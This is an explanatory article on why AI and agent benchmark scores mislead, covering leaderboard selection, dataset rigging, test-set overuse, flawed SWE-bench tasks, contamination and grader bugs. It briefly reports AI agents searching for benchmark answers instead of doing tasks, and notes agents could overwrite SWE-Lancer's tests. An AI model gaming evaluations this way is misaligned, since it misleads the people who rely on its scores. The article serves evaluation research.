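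The rules have since become stricter. Under a policy published in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, its released model got only a "provisional" score until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The site also promised to list retired models and to share all the votes behind the ranking. By April 2026, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every model tested before release had a preliminary score until enough fresh votes came in. A developer that wanted a ranking before the public release had to confirm in writing that the ranked model was identical to the released one.

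Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to set a strict limit, such as three versions at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither change. Developers may still test several versions, and Arena shares the results with them privately.

Fresh votes remove luck from a score, but the developer still benefits from having learned which version voters like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the leaderboard's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable if the aim is a pleasant chat product, but a customer who wants correct answers has less reason to welcome it, because voters may also reward style.

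The problem is harder to fix for agents, because developers usually run the public tasks themselves and no new votes come in afterwards to correct the result.

### How many datasets would a developer have to train on?

A developer can also raise a score by training on the benchmark's own questions. Many rankings combine dozens of datasets, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of those datasets a developer would need to train on to reach first place. The paper treats the ranking as an election in which datasets are voters, models are candidates, and training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to put one candidate first. It assumes that training raises the model's score on that dataset to 100% and changes nothing else, which makes manipulation easier than it would be in practice.

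What a leaderboard rewards depends on how it combines scores from different datasets. In an invented case with 24 datasets, the leader averages 75% and a developer's model scores 50% on each. If the ranking uses a plain average, the developer has to make up 24 × 25 = 600 points in total. If training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100%, a gain of 50 points, then training on 12 datasets is enough to catch up.

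Some rankings instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Suppose the leader's mean win rate is 95% and the developer's model has a win rate of 50% on each of the 24 datasets. The developer must make up 24 × 45 = 1,080 points. Matching or beating every other model on a dataset gains 50 points, so the developer's model must do this on 22 of the 24. A few perfect scores can raise a weak model's plain average a lot, but they help less here because a win counts the same whether the margin is one point or forty.

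The real results are similar. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks under a plain average and 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects and results for 22 models, the medians were 16 and 44.5 subjects.

Models near the top need to train on fewer datasets to reach first place, and their developers have the most to gain. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the existing leader, could have ranked first under a plain average by training on five subjects or fewer. Under the mean win rate, only the existing leader could have. Finding the smallest set of datasets is computationally hard in general, but Gordienko and colleagues could solve it exactly for these benchmarks, so the difficulty does little to stop developers from finding it.

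With a mean win rate, adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. This is partly why HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, used plain averages for a new leaderboard in 2025. An agent's success rate is also a plain average. On a test with 300 tasks, an agent five percentage points behind the leader could match it by memorising solutions to 15 tasks it currently fails.

### Honest selection, undisclosed selection and gaming

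Choosing the best of several versions is normal engineering, since a developer needs some way to decide which one to release. The selection is honest if the developer tests the chosen version again on new tasks, or at least reports how many versions it tried so that readers can discount the score. If the developer withholds that number, the selection is undisclosed. The score contains just as much luck, but outsiders can no longer correct for it. Deliberate gaming goes further, because the developer changes what it submits to raise the score without making the product better for its users.

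Undisclosed selection can also distort comparisons between companies. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in early September 2026. Google and Meta say in their notes that they took many competitors' scores from public leaderboards or the competitors' own announcements. This is reasonable if the test conditions match, but a company can search for the best settings and harness for its own model while using an old or less favourable result for a rival.

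The tables sometimes give very different scores for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. Meta's figure matches the lower of the two partial scores on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. On AutomationBench, Meta gives Opus 5 a higher score than Anthropic does, 50.3% compared with 26.9%. Meta therefore didn't always choose figures that made its rival look worse, and the differences may come from the test versions and settings.

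Meta's Llama 4 entry is closer to gaming the leaderboard. Meta disclosed that the entry was experimental, but it had tuned that version for conversation, and the public couldn't download the model that earned the prominent rank.

The evidence is weaker in another case that Branford and Kraft discuss. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark by Epoch AI, and then advertised its o3 model with a score on it in December 2024. The two organisations had kept the funding secret until the launch, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft treat this as gaming, but the facts they give show an undisclosed conflict of interest, not that OpenAI broke the agreement.

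## Do agents overfit the tasks they are tested on?

A developer can overfit a benchmark by repeatedly changing an agent, running the test, and keeping whatever raised the score, even without training on the answers or hiding any results. Some of the gains may then hold only on the tasks in the test, which is called adaptive overfitting. It differs from the winner's curse because each new version builds on what the developer learned from earlier scores.

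### Random answers that climb a leaderboard

For k models fixed in advance and a test with n examples, the textbook margin of error grows roughly as √(log k / n). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that the worst case is about √(k / n) if each submission can respond to earlier scores. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the first margin by about 41% and the second tenfold.

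Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that reaches the worse rate without any knowledge of the problem. Their example is a contest with 12,000 yes-or-no questions. The public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them, the other 8,000 decide the final result, and competitors don't know which are which. The attack has three steps:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
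3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

A list of random answers scores 50% on average on the 4,000 leaderboard questions, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√4000), or 0.79 points. The lists that score above 50% do so by 0.63 points on average, so each has a 50.63% chance of being right on any leaderboard question. If 400 of 800 lists score above 50% and vote on each answer, right votes outnumber wrong ones by about 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. The best single list of the 800 would score only about 52.5%. On the other 8,000 questions, the combined list is still right half the time.

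The attack adds about 0.23 × √(k / n) to the score when k is well below n. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, rounded scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to affect the attack. Stopping it would have required rounding to steps larger than about 1/√n, or 1.6 points here.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to tell competitors less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows for each team:

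1. Choose a step size η, such as one percentage point. The team has no best score yet.
2. When the team submits, compute its score on the hidden answers.
3. If the score beats the team's best by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

For example, if a team's best score is 70% and its next submission scores 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. If the following submission scores 71.4%, the leaderboard shows 71%, and the team now needs more than 72% to see any change.

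With one-point steps, a team's published score can rise at most about 100 times, however often it submits. From each of its other submissions, the team learns only that the result was not much better than its previous best. This keeps the error of the published best score to the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples, so even a large number of submissions adds little error. This guarantee is weaker than √(log k / n), which no method can beat. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4.

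Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares each new submission with the best earlier one, question by question, and requires an improvement larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of those differences. Under the random-answer attack, this version's error was no larger than chance alone would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, it changed only a few of the top ten rankings. A team can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

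### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Most benchmarks have no such protection, and researchers tuned models on the same ImageNet images for years. When Recht and colleagues tested models on new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but newer models lost less than older ones. Serious adaptive overfitting should have had the opposite effect, with newer models improving on the old images but not on the new ones. The newer models' advantage was larger on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images that far more researchers had the computing power to tune on. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on a new one. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%.

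"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop in accuracy on its new test sets to harder images. To test this, it compared three ImageNet test sets built from the same pool of photographs, in which paid workers had marked the ones that showed a given category. On the set that best matched the original in how often workers chose each image, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On the set of images that workers chose most often, it was 2.1 points higher. Every image was correctly labelled, so a seemingly minor choice about which photographs to include moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

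This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, because the results would look much the same if years of reuse had made all models lose the same number of points. Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner check because the company splits each test at random into a public part and a private part, which should be equally hard. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part is used for the final ranking.

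Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests. The busiest contest scored on accuracy had 35,247 submissions. The two scores agreed closely in most contests, and even among the top submissions they typically differed by less than one percentage point. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps. In one, the data wasn't split properly. The other four had very little data. For example, one public test had 90 examples, and another contest used recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

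The damage was much smaller than the theory allows, perhaps partly because researchers follow something like the Ladder without intending to. If they only ask whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they learn little from most tests. Blum and Hardt suggested this in 2015.

Researchers also submit models that resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models had been equally accurate but made errors independently, the figure would have been 62%. Testing a thousand nearly identical models therefore gives far fewer chances for a lucky score than testing a thousand independent ones.

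The number of possible answers also affects overfitting. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a yes-or-no contest, but rules out only one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, showed that with m categories, worst-case overfitting falls from √(k / n) to roughly the larger of √(k / (mn)) and k / n, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 categories, the first term is about 32 times smaller than √(k / n).

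Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations contribute. The first two depend on how people normally behave, so they would not protect a benchmark from someone who sets out to exploit its scores.

### Why agents may be different

Agent benchmarks are tiny by these standards. The eight in Ndzomga's 2026 study have between 45 and 307 tasks each, and WebArena has 812, less than a tenth of the suggested minimum. With 300 tasks and 100 agents fixed in advance, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of 12 points at 95% confidence, even before anyone adapts an agent to the test.

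Agent developers also learn much more from each test than Kaggle competitors, who get back a single score. A developer running WebArena can read the tasks, the grading code and a full log of every failed attempt, then fix the failures one at a time. The Ladder doesn't help here because developers score their own runs, so no one can withhold the results.

Random clicking almost never completes a task, so the majority-vote attack has no successful random attempts to combine. The main danger is therefore that developers tailor an agent to tasks they can see. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes an example on WebArena.

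The example was SteP, the agent with hand-written instructions for recurring subtasks. Many WebArena tasks require visiting a user's profile on the discussion forum. SteP's instructions told the model to build the profile's address by adding "/user/" and the username to the forum's address. This always works on WebArena's forum, but the rule is specific to that website and would fail if the owner changed the address format. An agent that had to find the profile by looking around the page might score lower on WebArena but work better on other sites.

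SteP's developers broke no rule. WebArena had no held-out tasks, meaning tasks that its organisers kept from developers, so nothing penalised a shortcut of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and concluded that many had inadequate held-out sets and some had none. What counts as adequate depends on how general the agent is supposed to be:

| What the agent is meant to do | What the benchmark should hold out |
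|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples that differ from the public ones |
| Any task in one field, such as using websites | Kinds of task that developers haven't seen |
| Any task in any field | Whole fields that developers haven't seen |

A random tenth of WebArena's tasks would therefore be a poor held-out set for testing a general web agent. Many of the held-out tasks would need the same forum profiles as the other tasks, and SteP's address rule would work on them too.

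Kapoor and colleagues also showed that a leaderboard can lead researchers to credit the wrong method. They retested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. None was significantly more accurate than plain GPT-4 when it was allowed to retry failed programs up to five times, with increasing randomness. One agent cost more than 50 times as much to run as GPT-4 with retries. The agents' developers had attributed the high scores to planning and self-correction without comparing their agents with simple retrying.

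### Training in copies of the test sites

Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained agents on the same websites that the benchmarks use for testing. WebRL, for example, greatly raised a small model's WebArena score by training it on new tasks in WebArena's shop, forum and other sites. The model could have earned that score by learning to use websites in general or by learning where the menus are on these particular sites. Only a test on other websites, or on the same ones after a redesign, would show the difference.

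*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, therefore recommends separating training from testing by environment as well as by task. An agent that trained on WebArena should ideally be tested on different websites, types of task and levels of difficulty. The strictest test the guide lists puts the agent in a new environment with no further training. An evaluator can also give the agent a few demonstrations there first, or train it in several environments in turn and check whether it still performs well in the earlier ones.

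Training an agent on a copy of a website is reasonable if the agent will work on that site. A company could build a replica of its own order system and train an agent there for months. The agent's score would predict its performance on the company's real system, but would predict very little about its performance on other companies' systems.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of an agent benchmark becoming less useful over time comes from programming. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report or request and the project's code from before the human fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. These include tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and tests that already passed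 and should still pass.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to monitor how well its models could work on their own, which it treats as a safety question. It suspected that faulty tasks made the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one such task, based on a bug report from the machine learning library scikit-learn about a setting that the program ignored. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

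OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them found a serious fault. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark using the same harness. Success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the filter had probably removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen the tasks in training, because the reports and fixes were public.

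SWE-bench Verified became the standard score to report in model announcements. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

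In one of these, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the project fixed at the same time. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best model was already close to that limit. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Its page for *SWE-bench Verified* results is now labeled "Flawed".

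The investigation also found contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires an unstated option called "edit_only". GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the substance of human-written fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code.

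These tests show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. This can happen without cheating, because a model can learn the answers during ordinary training on public code. It also makes the ImageNet and Kaggle retests less reassuring, since they concern people who reuse a test's scores, whereas a contaminated model may have learned the answers themselves.

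### The successor fails its audit

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks built in a similar way. By July 2026, the best success rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation after five months.

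If 30% of the tasks are broken, a top score of 80.3% is surprisingly high. Part of the explanation is that some faults make a task easier. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests accepted incomplete fixes. About 25% of the tasks have other faults, such as unstated requirements, but the best model failed fewer than 20% of all tasks. It must therefore have passed some of the tasks with these other faults, perhaps by following conventions in the surrounding code and perhaps because the fix was in its training data. OpenAI found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

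Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the companies know about the problem. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorisation in footnotes to their coding scores. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with audit results, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI published its overall findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

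Ganhotra also cites a 2024 paper by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older programming benchmarks. Models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. These gaps fit the same pattern, though they may be partly because common problems are also easier.

### Do the rankings survive?

Broken and leaked tasks would matter less if they changed every agent's score by the same amount, because the rankings would stay the same. Ndzomga's study offers some support for relying on rankings. Ndzomga used some of a benchmark's tasks to predict agents' scores and rankings, and the predicted rankings were much more accurate than the predicted scores. The difference was largest on Online-Mind2Web, where score predictions for agents with an unfamiliar harness were worse than guessing the average, yet the rank correlation stayed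 above 0.90. Across the benchmarks, the best method correctly ordered about 90% of pairs of agents with an unfamiliar harness.

Ndzomga also tested the method on agents that arrived later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 started with 50 agents in October 2025 and gained 51 more over the next three and a half months. The method chose tasks using only the earlier agents' results and still ranked the later agents well, with a correlation of about 0.90 for this kind of test. The study recommends running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish between agents. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

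But the smaller set of tasks is part of the full benchmark, and both are public. An agent would rank too high on both if its developers had tuned it to the whole benchmark or its model had memorised the answers.

An ImageNet-style retest could show whether agents keep their ranking on new tasks. Researchers would write new tasks for the same websites, following the original procedure, and keep them secret. If newer agents had improved on the public tasks but barely on the secret ones, the likely cause would be adaptive overfitting or contamination. If the gains carried over, the next test would use websites that none of the agents had trained on.

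## Can a score change when the agent has not?

A retest on new tasks can reveal overfitting only if the rest of the test stays the same. A fault or a changed setting in the grader or harness can move a score by tens of points even when the model has not changed.

### Valid tasks and valid verdicts

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a score. A task is valid if every agent with the skill being tested can complete it and no other agent can. A verdict is valid if the grader passes every agent that completes the task and fails the rest.

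Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific questions, such as whether the tester clears leftover data before each task and whether the grader accepts different wordings of a right answer. Other questions cover how openly the developers report a benchmark's weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid verdicts, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

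In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the grader checks only that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. Its 38% success rate is higher than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. Because it behaves the same way every time, its pass^8, the chance of passing a task in all eight attempts, is also 38%.

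Deleting these tasks would be a poor remedy, because refusing is a real skill. It would be simpler to publish the score of an agent that does nothing alongside the other scores, so that readers know the baseline.

| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% with no job done |
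| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Graders overlook irrelevant additions and accept some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low |

These sizes aren't directly comparable. The first two are what a useless or dishonest agent could score, and an agent that would have refused the impossible requests anyway gains nothing from τ-bench's fault. The OSWorld figure is for one agent, UI-TARS, on 46 browser tasks, 13 of which no longer worked. Those 13 are 28% of the 46, so an error of 28 points means UI-TARS would have passed all 13. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same error is about 3.5 points.

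Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not run it. Fixing this and another fault reduced overestimation by 33 points. Some developers of newer benchmarks now apply the checklist themselves. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that its main gap is the lack of a human baseline.

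### Grading the steps as well as the result

OSWorld grades the end state, using a program that inspects the files and settings after the agent has stopped. An agent gets zero whether it fails at the first step or the ninth, and an agent that reaches the right result by unacceptable means gets full marks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades the steps instead. It divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and an agent has to complete the earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones.

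An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades each run from its full record, which can include hundreds of screenshots, by marking which subgoals the agent completed. To check these grades, 25 annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs. The model's grades matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second person's labels.

But the main score is the share of tasks on which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so the judge's errors on individual subgoals accumulate. If those errors were independent, the judge would get all the subgoals right on only about 0.941^9.2, or 57%, of tasks. The real figure is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in confusing tasks.

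Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro. MiniMax M3, a model with downloadable weights, drops from 75.2% to 28.9%. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so this drop doesn't by itself show that end-state grading inflated MiniMax M3's OSWorld score. OSWorld-Pro's tasks need 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 for OSWorld, and some run on versions of Linux that OSWorld doesn't use. MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks with less common applications but only 10.1% of those on unfamiliar systems.

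*NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on transactions with digital tokens, measures the grader's effect by scoring the same 3,195 recorded runs in two ways. Grading only the final state accepted 63 runs that the full grader had rejected, mostly for granting a permission that the task forbade. The largest rise in any model's score was 0.031, and two pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks. At least on this benchmark, grading only the final state changes the ranking little, although a user might care a great deal about the forbidden permissions.

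Grading the steps is more useful for diagnosis. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks brought it closer to a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 completed one task despite a stretch of 59 steps that achieved nothing. But each subgoal specifies an application, so an agent that produced the same file with a short program might lose credit for a good solution.

### Nine benchmarks in one harness

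In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tried to remove another source of variation by running models through shared software. HAL covers nine models and nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The software runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, records every call to a model and adds up the cost. Before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

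HAL also compared harnesses on Online-Mind2Web, the live web benchmark. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so the choice of harness favours one company's models or the other's. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to test and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, and their scores were two points apart. Specialised harnesses beat HAL's general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on a second benchmark and 11 of 12 on a third.

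Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting scored the same or worse in 21 of them. They write in the abstract that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Many of the differences could be chance. HAL's airline test has 50 tasks and its leaderboard entries come from single runs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. "High" reasoning for the Claude models meant only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.

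The logs of these runs showed problems that weren't visible in the scores. Some agents looked for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the task. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Sometimes the instructions conflicted. In AssistantBench, a web research test, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find it, but the harness's instructions were to write something and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had no answer, and the grader scored the explanation as a wrong answer.

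Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without telling anyone. In those cases the agent has changed, but the leaderboard still shows the same name.

### Conversations that nobody graded

HAL's general-purpose harness, the Generalist, seemed to do especially badly on τ-bench's airline tasks. Nine models had run with both the Generalist and Tool-Calling, a harness written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing bookings, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are much less accurate than agents built for a benchmark.

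Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to how conversations end. τ-bench's grader runs only when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist usually finished its work, sent a closing message and quit before the simulated customer could send the signal. HAL then stored a zero, the same score a failed task gets. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

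Because HAL publishes its logs, Liu could rescore the agents without running them again. Liu replayed their recorded actions in a copy of the airline's database and applied the benchmark's own rule to the result. The Generalist's overall success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which turned the gap into a tie.

| Model | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded | Tool-Calling, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
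| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| o3 | 20% | 38% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 37% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 32% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 24% | 31% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, though mostly by a few points, and the overall tie depends heavily on its 11-point lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the correction also comes from lookup tasks, which an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, under the same generous rule that passes the do-nothing agent. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passed conversations behind that rise contain the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

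The audit therefore shows that the two harnesses do about equally well under τ-bench's rule. It is less certain that they serve customers equally well, especially since, according to HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

Liu found two more errors in HAL. Its logging software sometimes records one model call twice, as an outer call and an inner call, and the cost column added both. Reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard listed one Claude Opus 4.1 entry at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Because the error doesn't affect every run equally, it changes which agents look like good value. It's too small to explain the ninefold difference on Online-Mind2Web, which would still be more than fourfold if only the higher figure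 had been doubled.

The other error affects people who study or train on the logs. τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the same environment to find the correct end state, and the software added those steps to the list of the agent's actions. The added steps appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent used no tools, yet the log contains the whole reference solution.

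### New grading code for old runs

When developers repair a grader, they can apply the new version to saved runs instead of paying for new ones. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found that the new scores can also mislead. A well-documented repair to its banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another release changed the pass criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks, with no notice that old and new scores weren't comparable. When Liu graded 800 older runs under the new criteria, 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction, and two models swapped places.

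The telecom tasks produced the largest error. In some saved runs, the agent works alone and also operates the customer's phone. The re-grading program identifies these runs by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed action on the phone failed. It printed warnings about individual actions but no error, and reported scores 59 to 82 points lower than before, including one that fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause. Liu gives no example of anyone publishing one of these false scores.

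Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026, and HAL's maintainers confirmed all three and added warnings to the site within five weeks. On the airline page, they now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound. By 3 November, the published scores and costs hadn't changed, and a volunteer's repair for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

Liu proposes five inexpensive checks:

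- Publish the share of runs that the grader actually graded. "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers at once.
- Count each model call once, and print the ratio between the total with and without nested calls. A ratio of exactly two reveals double counting.
- Label every action in a log with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- Name the version of the grader behind each score, publish a before-and-after table whenever it changes, and stop the re-grading if too many replayed actions fail.
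- Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable logs, because a warning on a website doesn't reach people who already have a copy.

These checks would have caught the errors in the audit, but they wouldn't reveal a rule that passes an agent for doing nothing. Finding such a rule takes a review of the tasks and verdicts, like the one by Zhu and colleagues. Liu's evidence comes from only two leaderboards, so the claim that such errors are common elsewhere is a prediction, though a plausible one, since other benchmarks also grade conversations only after they end. Liu's first analysis, in September, wrongly counted 73 graded conversations as ungraded, and Liu corrected it in November.

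### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize runs the test, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% in its launch announcement and mentioned the harness in a footnote.

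Before Astra came out, OpenAI argued for this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's models reason privately before each action. The standard harness deleted that reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and summarises old material when space runs out. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in its products. With both settings on, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text.

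The harness also changes the effect of reasoning effort, which may help explain why HAL's results on reasoning were so mixed:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A model gains a lot from thinking harder on each move if it has to work the game out again every time, but little if it remembers its conclusions. The model that remembered was also cheaper to run, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% result, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

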